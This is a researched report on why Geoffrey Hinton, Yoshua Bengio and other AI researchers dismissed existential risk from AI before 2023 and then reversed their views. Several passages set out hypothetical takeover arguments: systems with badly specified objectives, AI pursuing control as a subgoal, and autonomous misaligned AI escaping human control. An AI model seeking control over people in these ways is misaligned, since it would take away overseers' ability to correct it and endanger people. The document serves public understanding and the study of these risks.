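# How Hinton, Bengio and other AI researchers explained their earlier dismissal of AI risk

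## The 2023 reversals and the dismissals that came before them

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped develop deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI. Deep learning trains a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, by slightly adjusting the strengths of the connections between units with each example until the network does its task well. In the spring of 2023, both men warned publicly that advanced AI might destroy humanity or cause it to lose control of its future. Neither had treated this as a pressing danger in the 2010s. Several other prominent researchers changed their minds around the same time, and some have since tried to explain their earlier thinking.

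Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who argue that this risk is real imagine a system more intelligent than the people who gave it its objectives. If those objectives were badly specified, the system may pursue them in ways that nobody foresaw and nobody can reverse, even if it doesn't hate anyone. The worry is mostly about human-level AI, which can do roughly everything a human mind can do (many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and whatever comes after it.

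Hinton and Bengio got much of their attention because of their standing in the field. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave them and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, its 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour. ACM (2019) credited the three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Before 2023 the warnings that made headlines came largely from people outside the field, above all the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Researchers could answer that such people did not know the technology, but they could not say that of Hinton. LeCun did not change his mind and has argued publicly with Hinton and Bengio. He has called existential fears "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. The three share a prize and much the same knowledge but disagree, so expertise alone cannot explain either view.

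### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The letter also covers propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a signature is only weak evidence of what the signer thought about extinction.

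News that Hinton had left Google came out on 1 May 2023. Three days later, the Associated Press article *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reported that he had resigned so that he could speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, for reasons related to how digital systems learn and share what they have learned. He now thought machines were very close to surpassing people.

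The most explicit document came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Bengio, whom the organisation describes as the two most-cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. No leader of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

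Not every signatory had changed sides. Russell, for example, had been warning about the risk for years. In this report, "convert" means a researcher who once dismissed the risk and later took it seriously in public.

### What dismissal sounded like in the 2010s

Dismissing existential risk from AI means treating it as not worth present concern, whether by denying it, postponing it or ignoring it. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, dismissed it when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The interview first ran on the site Fusion, and Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), which points readers to it, is dated 27 February 2015.

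Ng also had an argument behind the joke. He allowed that some AI might turn evil, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but he saw no productive way to work on something so remote. His technical reason for thinking it remote was that translation systems had already processed more paired English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that the human learning algorithm must be very different, and that human-level AI would need significantly new ideas. He also cited his colleagues' views, saying that sentience was not something "most of the people I talk to" thought the field was on the path to. A year later, in March 2016, he used the Mars line again at a conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported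 that he did not mind other people forming committees to study the matter, "but I don't want to be on it".

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, also argued that human-level AI was a long way off. In October 2016, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he put the existential risks that Musk talked about "decades away if not centuries away". His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60 percent, even on multiple-choice questions. Etzioni had also polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for their distinction as researchers. By his account none of them expected a machine as smart as people within ten years, 67 percent thought it would take 25 years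 or longer, and 25 percent answered "never". He granted that they could be wrong, then asked whom the public should trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood".

Etzioni had already used the poll in MIT Technology Review as evidence against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the risk to a wide readership. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore climate change. They noted that Bostrom had put the question of danger to the 100 most-cited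 AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or worse. That category is much broader than extinction. The objection to Etzioni's inference still holds, because a distant date may justify postponing work on a risk but is not evidence that the risk is small. It works less well against Ng, who claimed that early work would be unproductive.

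In his response, dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni did not address the point about his question, but he apologised for quoting an unnamed AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The insult gives some idea of how a senior researcher could talk about people who raised the subject of AI risk, though a single remark is weak evidence about the whole profession.

LeCun relied less on the argument that advanced AI was far off. In a Quora question-and-answer session, apparently in mid-2016, he did not rule out an existential threat but thought that people "would have to be very stupid to let that happen". According to City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he argued that the will to dominate is a human trait, which a machine would have only if someone built it in. Even then, he said, people could build a second AI to destroy the first, and given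 equal computing resources the specialised attacker would win, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also thought in April 2017 that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, Wall Street Journal).

Yann LeCun returned to the point about domination in September 2019, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status, but that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They added that AI systems never went through natural selection, have no survival instinct, and can serve whatever goals people set for them. This argument works well against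 the film plot in the title, but less well against the concern about badly specified objectives, in which the trouble starts with the goals that people set.

Other researchers held the same view, and Sherman (2015) collected several of their statements that March in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said "There is no existential threat", though he limited this to "the coming decades". Michael Littman of Brown University worried about algorithmic traders crashing the economy and power grids overreacting, but called predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic".

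### The open letter of January 2015

These researchers did not speak for everyone. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would talk candidly. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter that followed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The institute's published list of signatories includes Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind.

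The letter's wording was far milder than that of the 2023 statement, although the names on it make it look like an early version. Gizmodo quoted the central sentences, in which the signatories called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and described work on making AI "robust and beneficial" as timely. A researcher could agree with all of that without expecting a catastrophe, and LeCun evidently did. So did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, another signatory, whom Sherman quoted two months later on the prospect of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

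Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped write the letter, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us". He doubted that a system could suddenly become vastly more capable once it had enough computing power. In many problems the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even a huge increase in hardware may help little. He thought people with 20 or 30 years in the field understood this better than newcomers did. Selman and Horvitz had together chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, so both were aware of the question and still calm about it.

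It is hard to establish how many researchers were seriously worried at the time. Popular Science put them "in the extreme minority", but this was a journalist's impression, and the organisers would not release a full list of who had been in San Juan. Some certainly were worried, including Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander gathered other cases in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, among them David McAllester, an AAAI fellow whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. McAllester thought it inevitable that intelligent machines would come to design better versions of themselves.

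### What "dismissal" can mean, and whether it spread

"Dismissal" can describe three different states of mind. A researcher may have considered the risk and judged it small or distant, which is how Ng, Etzioni and LeCun presented themselves. Another may never have considered it, being busy with current research and having no reason to think decades ahead. A third may have had doubts but kept them private.

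Researchers with a considered view of AI risk tend to leave quotations stating it. If a researcher said nothing about the subject in 2015, the silence could reflect either inattention or unspoken doubt. The evidence then has to come from researchers' later explanations of their earlier views, which need to be checked, where possible, against what they said or wrote before they changed their minds.

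The individual explanations raise the question of whether researchers reached their views separately or took them from one another. Agreement among fifty experts that a danger is remote is strong evidence if each of them examined it, but it is worth little more than the opinion of two if only two did and the rest went along. The same question applies to the reversals. The extinction statement came exactly six months after the release of ChatGPT, and that timing fits either explanation, because everyone saw the same new machines at once and also saw Hinton and Bengio change their minds.

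Social scientists call a view *independent judgment* when a person reaches it by weighing the evidence, even if others reach the same view from the same evidence. Agreement alone therefore does not show that researchers copied one another, since in 2015 anyone in the field could see how badly machines translated Chinese. In an *information cascade*, each person follows what earlier people did and disregards their own evidence. Doing so need not be foolish or timid, because the earlier people may well know something they do not. Ng's appeal to his colleagues' views and Etzioni's appeal to his poll fit a cascade, but they fit equally well with two people who had made up their own minds and were citing support.

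In *reputational herding*, by contrast, people agree with their colleagues, whatever they privately believe, because being wrong alone would hurt their reputations more than being wrong together. In *pluralistic ignorance*, many members of a group privately doubt a view, but each believes that the others hold it, so the view looks more popular than it is. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement evidently thought that something was keeping people quiet. They wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and they offered their one-sentence statement as a way to overcome that difficulty.

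## Geoffrey Hinton's explanation, checked against what he said in 2015

Hinton explained in several interviews when he left Google in the spring of 2023 why he had not raised the alarm before. He had thought that human-level AI was much further off. Then a language model passed a test that he had expected machines to keep failing for years, and he gave up a belief he had held for nearly his whole career, that the brain learns better than any artificial network. These explanations are unusually easy to check because a magazine reporter heard him discuss the same subject with Nick Bostrom in 2015.

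### The reasons he gave in 2023

In a New York Times interview of 1 May 2023, quoted by the economist Joshua Gans, Hinton said that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans but that most thought it was "way off". He had agreed with the majority: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." In another interview that spring he gave a new estimate of five to 20 years. He gave the Spectator the same range. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), published there on 6 May, quotes him as expecting machines smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years".

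For years, Hinton had told people that it would be a long time before machines could explain why a joke was funny, and he thought of this as "a kind of litmus test". He then made up a joke and asked PaLM, a Google large language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text), why it was funny. PaLM explained it clearly. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus, and he concluded that this "might just be a much better form of intelligence", in which case "it'll replace us".

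A new joke is a reasonable test because the system cannot simply look up the explanation. But a new joke can still closely resemble thousands of old ones, and Hinton could not remember which joke he had used, so nobody can judge how hard it was. He told a different story in Joshua Rothman's November profile of him for The New Yorker, which Chip Scanlan later republished with annotations. In that story, Hinton answered an interview request from Fox News with the line "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT replied that he was calling Fox fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing Fox to the addictive drug OxyContin. Both stories may well be true, but Fox wanted to talk to him about AI, so its request probably came after his warnings had made him famous. In that case, only the PaLM joke could have helped to change his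 mind.

PaLM also contradicted Hinton's belief that software would have to become far more complex, more like a brain, before it could do much more. Though large for a program, PaLM was tiny compared with a brain, yet it could follow his joke. He told Lazarus that "for 49 of the 50 years" he had worked on neural networks, he had believed that brains were better and that his own programs were "kind of wimpy attempts to mimic the brain". (Fifty years is about right, since he says in an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh that he arrived there as a graduate student in AI in 1972.) Later, on receiving a medal from University College Dublin, he said that he had believed brains were better until the beginning of 2023.

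### Why he stopped believing that brains were better

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights. In a digital computer each weight is a number, so anyone who has the numbers can load them into a second machine and run a network that behaves exactly like the first.

Suppose that thousands of identical copies of a model each read different documents. Each copy works out how to adjust every weight to predict its own documents better. The copies then average their adjustments, and each applies the result. With just two copies, if one finds that a certain weight should go up by 0.03 and the other finds that it should go down by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned something from documents it never read.

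People cannot do this. No two brains have the same wiring, so a list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. A person has to explain or demonstrate what they know, and the learner has to adjust their own connections until they can do it too. Two days after the Times article came out, Hinton told a conference that passing on what he knew about quantum mechanics would be "a long, painful process", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Speech carries a few bytes a second, while linked computers can exchange gigabytes. In a BBC interview that Fortune (2023) quoted on 2 May, Hinton said this sharing was "as if you had 10,000 people" and all of them automatically knew whatever one of them had learned.

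Hinton supported the comparison with rough figures. He told Lazarus that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and runs on about 30 watts. A model such as GPT-4 has something like one trillion connections, and he told the conference that such models know a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, these figures mean that the models hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. The exact ratio means little, because nobody knows how to count what a person knows, and a count of facts leaves out skills such as walking, but Hinton's argument depends only on the gap being large. The brain uses far less energy, however. Hinton told Rothman that a brain-like machine might need 30 watts, while today's systems need a megawatt, more than 30,000 times as much.

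The gap in knowledge comes partly from how much the models read, which running many copies makes possible. Hinton also began to suspect that their method of learning was better than the brain's. Most networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm he helped make famous with a 1986 paper. It starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards layer by layer, calculating how much each connection contributed to the error and therefore how much to change that connection. Hinton and his co-authors wrote in that paper that brains probably do not learn this way, and he spent his last years at Google looking for a method that a brain could use.

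He wanted to run the new method on special chips whose connection strengths, like the brain's, would be physical properties of the hardware. Such chips would need very little power, but nobody could copy the strengths from one chip to another. Each machine would "have to go to school", as he put it to Rothman, and its knowledge would be lost when someone took it apart. He called the idea "mortal computing". His brain-like methods worked in small networks but fell further behind backpropagation as the networks grew. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he remembers suddenly thinking that "it might not be my fault" and that digital systems might just be better.

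This reason deserves more weight than the joke because it comes from years of his own experiments, whose results he could judge for himself. It also explains how a discovery about learning could shorten his timeline so much. While he thought the brain had the better design, he had reason to expect that researchers would have to work out how brains learn before machines could match people, which could take generations. If the existing machine design was already better, they mainly had to make it bigger.

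LeCun gave Rothman reasons to doubt the comparison. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours with hardly any supervision, he said, whereas self-driving cars had needed hundreds of thousands of hours of training and detailed maps of whole cities. He and Hinton could both be right, because LeCun is comparing how much a learner gets out of each hour of experience and Hinton is comparing how much it can take in altogether. Hinton's argument also doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since a machine that learns faster than people would not necessarily try to harm them. For that he has a separate argument about subgoals, the intermediate goals that a system sets itself in order to reach the goal people have given it. He argues that more control helps with almost any goal, so an effective system will tend to seek it. To illustrate this, he described to Lazarus a baby who keeps dropping its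 spoon so that its mother will keep picking it up.

### "Kind of ignored", and self-censorship

Hinton told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He had worried instead about autonomous weapons, which he loathed, and about people such as Vladimir Putin using AI to spread fake news. That November, in the WNYC Studios radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks".

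He also suggested that working for Google may have affected what he said. He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving the company. He was 75 and found the technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's conduct without sounding like its employee, and he thought "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation", even one that never tells its staff what to say. He gave no example of anything he had held back.

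The last remark probably doesn't mean that he had been privately worried for years, since he says he changed his mind at the beginning of 2023 and he had left Google by the start of May. He had also been fairly outspoken while he worked there, making remarks about AI to a reporter in 2015 and an author in 2018 that were too blunt for corporate public relations.

### The conversation with Bostrom

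*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that year. An audience member objected to Bostrom's call to think about the design of AI in advance, saying that people could not control even basic computer worms, so they would have to work with AI and should not expect to contain it. Bostrom replied, with some frustration, that people tended to think either that the problem was "probably hopeless" or that it would solve itself, and that neither group saw any need to act now.

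Hinton was the keynote speaker. Near the end of the meeting, Khatchadourian saw him talking to Bostrom in a group of researchers. Hinton thought that AI would come "no sooner than 2070". He placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless".

Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton said, adding that agencies like the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but admitted that he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet", and smiled awkwardly. The word reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

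Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton made these remarks offhand at the end of a long day, and it is hard to know how much thought lay behind them. The word "hopeless" is also ambiguous. If he was picking up Bostrom's phrase, he meant that controlling AI was hopeless, which fits what he told Khatchadourian a few minutes later. But when Bostrom asked him to explain, he talked about governments, so he may have meant both.

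### Timelines and surprises

Hinton gave a date in 2015 and a range in 2018, so he did not invent his long timeline after the fact. He gave the range to the writer Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with leading AI researchers. Ford had asked him when a machine might hold a wide-ranging two-hour conversation as well as a person can. Ford let his interviewees revise their transcripts, so Hinton could have corrected his answer before publication. On the radio in 2023, Rothman described an even longer estimate that Hinton had apparently held in earlier decades.

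| When Hinton said it | What he estimated | Dates implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later | Khatchadourian |
| 2018 | A two-hour conversation at human level in 10 to 100 years | 2028 to 2118 | Ford |
| 2023, about the 1980s to 2000s | Maybe 100 years (Rothman's paraphrase) | 2080s to 2100s | WNYC Studios |
| 2023, about his recent view | 30 to 50 years or longer | 2053 to 2073 or later | Gans |
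| 2023, his new view | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Lazarus |

The date he gave in 2015 is, if anything, later than the one he remembered in 2023, so he was not exaggerating how far off AI had once seemed to him. A century was not a strange guess in the 1980s, when networks learned very little in a night of computing. Hinton worked out for Rothman that if he had started a program on a fast research computer in 1985 and left it running, today's fastest AI systems could catch up with it in less than a second. The earliest date is 2028 in both 2018 and 2023. The questions were not quite the same, but the far end of the range moved most, coming forward by 75 years.

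His surprise at language models is harder to confirm. In May 2015, The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* reported his prediction that computers would have "common sense" within a decade. He expected people to chat with them for fun and perhaps grow attached to them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived well within that decade, roughly when he had predicted conversational machines, so their arrival alone cannot explain why he shortened his forecast for human-level AI by decades. He may have grown more cautious by 2018, when he told Ford that it would be "quite a long time" before neural networks reasoned as well as people. Or he may always have expected good conversation to come long before general intelligence, until he saw how much such a small network could do.

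In the same Guardian interview, Hinton said "Irony is going to be hard to get" and joked that computers would reach the level of Americans before that of the British. Understanding irony is not quite the same as explaining a joke, as in his joke test, but the remark supports his claim that he had long expected humour to come late.

The 2018 interview also supports what he says about brains. Hinton told Ford that if the brain does not use backpropagation, then whatever it does use "would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems". He evidently still expected engineers to learn from the brain. But he already had most of the argument that later changed his mind. He said there was "no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that they would be of no use to him anyway. He also said that very advanced AI would have to be made up of communities of systems, because a community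 can see far more data than any single system.

He did not put the two points together in that interview. He told Ford that these communities would learn as people do, with some members extracting knowledge from the data and passing it on to the others through training. He had devised a method called distillation, in which a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one gives to several possible answers, so teaching may have been the natural way for him to imagine machines sharing knowledge. By 2023 he had noticed that identical copies do not need to teach one another. He needed no new information about computers to see this, but his failure to make the brain-like methods work gave him a reason to look again.

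### The argument about control

Hinton's 2015 and 2023 statements match most closely on control. When Lazarus interviewed him in 2023, Hinton asked for examples of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. He said the only one he knew was a mother and baby, because the mother "is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying". He had given Khatchadourian the same argument, exception and explanation in 2015. He still uses the example. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for people.

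This helps explain how he could change his mind so quickly. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and he thought such a thing would probably exist one day. Once he expected it within 20 years rather than after 2070, he had reason to be alarmed without changing any other belief. This leaves open whether a date in the 2070s was a good reason not to worry.

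Hinton did add to his argument after 2015. His 2015 remarks do not include the point about subgoals, so his argument then was only a general observation that the less intelligent rarely stay in charge. He also changed his mind about where the danger comes from. In 2015 he talked about governments. In 2018, when Ford asked whether the benefits of AI would outweigh the harms, he said that he did not know and that the answer lay with "social systems, not with the technology". By November 2023 he was telling Rothman that the technology was itself a problem, and that "we don't even know how to solve the technical problem".

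### Whether he had ignored the risk

"Ignored" fits the earlier evidence less well, though it may be fair for the 1980s. Hinton told Rothman that when he first saw *The Terminator*, in which a neural network called Skynet destroys most of humanity, he was pleased that the film made his technology look promising. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) remembers him as an "ebullient advocate" of neural networks and doubts that even he saw where they would lead.

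By 2015, though, he could state the problem of control in two sentences when a reporter asked, and in 2018 he went further. Ford had not yet brought up the dangers of AI when Hinton remarked that something else might well wipe out humanity before machines could hold that two-hour conversation. He called nuclear war and a virus engineered by a disgruntled graduate student existential threats "much bigger than AI", and said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems". He must have given the danger from AI at least some thought to rank it below the other two.

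"Ignore" is the right word if it means knowing about something and paying it no attention. In both interviews Hinton could discuss the control of AI, but he did not dwell on it, and when he chose the subject himself he talked about surveillance, weapons and war. The evidence rules out the stronger reading, that the idea had never occurred to him.

He has since come closer to that stronger reading. In a June 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had been slow to recognise the risk that machines would one day get smarter than people and make them irrelevant. He said that others had seen it 20 years ago, but that he had recognised only a few years ago that it was "a real risk that might be coming quite soon". His account of realising only recently that it might come soon is consistent with everything else he has said. But he is too hard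 on himself about how late he recognised the risk itself, because in 2015 he already expected human-level AI eventually and did not think people were likely to control it.

### Two reasons that he no longer gives

In 2015 Hinton gave two reasons for carrying on that are mostly absent from his later explanations. One was curiosity. He told Bostrom that he could give "the usual arguments" but that the truth was that he found discovery sweet. In 2023 he did give such arguments, telling Lazarus that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, which he himself called "the standard excuse". He also said that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain while the risks looked distant and uncertain, so that working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time". He may have believed all of this in 2015 too, but when Bostrom asked him directly, he set such arguments aside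 and gave a less flattering motive, of a kind people seldom invent for themselves.

Reporters have simplified Hinton's feelings about this too. Fortune, citing his Times interview, wrote that he regretted his life's work. But on the day the Times story came out he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets," and he later sent a journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien".

Hinton's 2023 explanations, which rest on the timeline and on what he learned about digital networks, also leave out hopelessness. Bostrom had complained during the conference that people who think control is hopeless see no point in working on it, and as the conference wound down Hinton said he was in the hopeless camp. If he meant that control was hopeless, then thinking the danger was far off was not the only thing that kept him from worrying, because a danger that nobody can do anything about is easy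 to put out of mind, however soon it might come.

By then Hinton no longer talked as if controlling AI were hopeless. At the conference in May 2023 he said he had no simple solution but people should "think hard about it and see whether there is a solution". In 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, and said companies could still build AI that cares about people, although hardly anyone was trying. A shorter timeline can explain why he became more worried about AI, but not why he also became more hopeful about controlling it.

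## Yoshua Bengio's explanation, checked against what he said in 2015 and 2016

Bengio spent most of his career in universities, so the self-censorship that Hinton described at Google explains little in his case. In 2018 Ford remarked to him that he was the only key figure in deep learning still working entirely in academia. Bengio's explanation of why he once dismissed existential risk is longer and more self-critical than Hinton's. The fullest version is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted on his website in August 2023. He wrote it partly to understand how "generally rational colleagues" could disagree so strongly about the danger.

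### The arguments he accepted

Bengio wrote that before 2023 he believed several arguments that were common among AI researchers and still are. He thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected AI to bring society large benefits well before it became dangerous. Because human-level AI seemed so distant, he imagined it would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it.

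Changing his mind about the timeline alone could remove most of Bengio's case for waiting. If human-level AI is 50 years away, nobody knows what it will look like, and the benefits will probably come first. If it is ten years away and resembles the systems researchers already have, they can start studying how to make it safe, and the benefits have little time to arrive first.

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, contains a sharper form of the argument about unknown designs. An imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out rules for airplane safety before the Wright brothers. Bengio begins his reply with "I used to think exactly like this" and says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

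The essay also gives reasons unrelated to dates. Bengio had been trying to find the principles behind intelligence since he started research in 1986. For most of his career, he did not ask whether people might use his results to do harm, because the work was academic and the results were so far from human abilities. He also thinks he "was not paying enough attention" to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

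In 2019 Bengio read an advance copy of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which sets out the danger of machines that do not behave as people intend. He says he understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still believed AI research was on a good path and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

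The two sets of reasons fit together awkwardly, because someone with good grounds for thinking a danger remote has no need to look away from it. Bengio doesn't say which mattered more. They may have worked together, since people tend to examine an argument less strictly when they like its conclusion, and "decades to centuries" was a convenient answer for someone who wanted to get on with his research.

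### From ChatGPT's mistakes to a shorter timeline

When ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Bengio's first reaction was to look for its failures. He found unusual cases in which it gave incoherent answers, and concluded that it was still a long way from "system 2" abilities. Psychologists use "system 1" for fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a face, and "system 2" for slow, deliberate thinking, such as checking a proof. Bengio thought deep learning had become good at system 1 and that system 2 was the main thing missing.

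He had held this view for years. He told Ford in 2018 that giving neural networks system 2 abilities was part of the path to human-level AI. In December 2019 he gave a keynote on the subject, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning", at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, as TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reported. So when he tested ChatGPT, he looked for and found the weakness that his own research was meant to fix.

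Within a month or two, the successes impressed Bengio more than the failures. He came to think that the best systems had largely mastered language and could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. He calls this "completely unexpected, for me and many others", even though he had worked on the underlying technique. According to TIME, he laid the foundations for modern language models in 2003 by showing that a neural network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word.

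In an April 2025 TED talk, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio dates his realisation to January 2023. He was playing with ChatGPT while his grandson Clarence played with old toys, and at some point Bengio realised that AI was moving faster than he had anticipated. That date fits the "month or two" in the essay.

GPT-4 followed in March, and Bengio saw clear progress on system 2 abilities. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and used more computing power and longer training, or better data. That was evidence against his argument, made in several papers, that such abilities would need ingredients that current systems lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that he hoped would close the gap. If existing methods were already closing part of it, and his might close the rest, human-level AI could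 not be as far away as he had assumed. In the essay he estimates that it is five to 20 years away, "with 90% confidence".

Taken literally, this means a nine in ten chance that human-level AI arrives between about 2028 and 2043. In the FAQ he gives the same range as a 95 percent interval for superhuman intelligence, so the figure is probably a rough judgment rather than a calculation. His accounts of his earlier view also vary. He has given it as "decades to centuries" and as 20 to 100 years, and in 2023 he told David Remnick of The New Yorker Radio Hour that researchers had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in maybe 50. These versions are compatible, and in all of them the danger is at least two decades away.

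GPT-4 was stronger evidence for Bengio's new estimate than his unfinished training method, because anyone could try GPT-4 and compare it with its predecessor. Only he and his colleagues could judge the training method, and researchers are often too hopeful about their own projects. However, his hope for the method led him to an unwelcome conclusion.

The FAQ includes a formula that shows how much can depend on the date. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments bring in no relevant new rules:

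- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences will prevent the catastrophe anyway.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

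The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C happens, or both. Suppose that B, C and D each have a probability of 50 percent. The bracket then comes to 75 percent, and the defences fail in half of those cases. A person who gives A a 1 percent chance gets a total risk of about 0.4 percent, while a person who gives it 40 percent gets 15 percent. They disagree only about how soon the technology will arrive. The formula counts only AI that people learn to build within ten years, so the first person's low figure may mean only that they expect the danger later.

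### From a shorter timeline to alarm

A week after signing the letter that called for a pause, Bengio said, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago." He said his opinion had changed because AI had accelerated unexpectedly. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* dates the quotation to 5 April.

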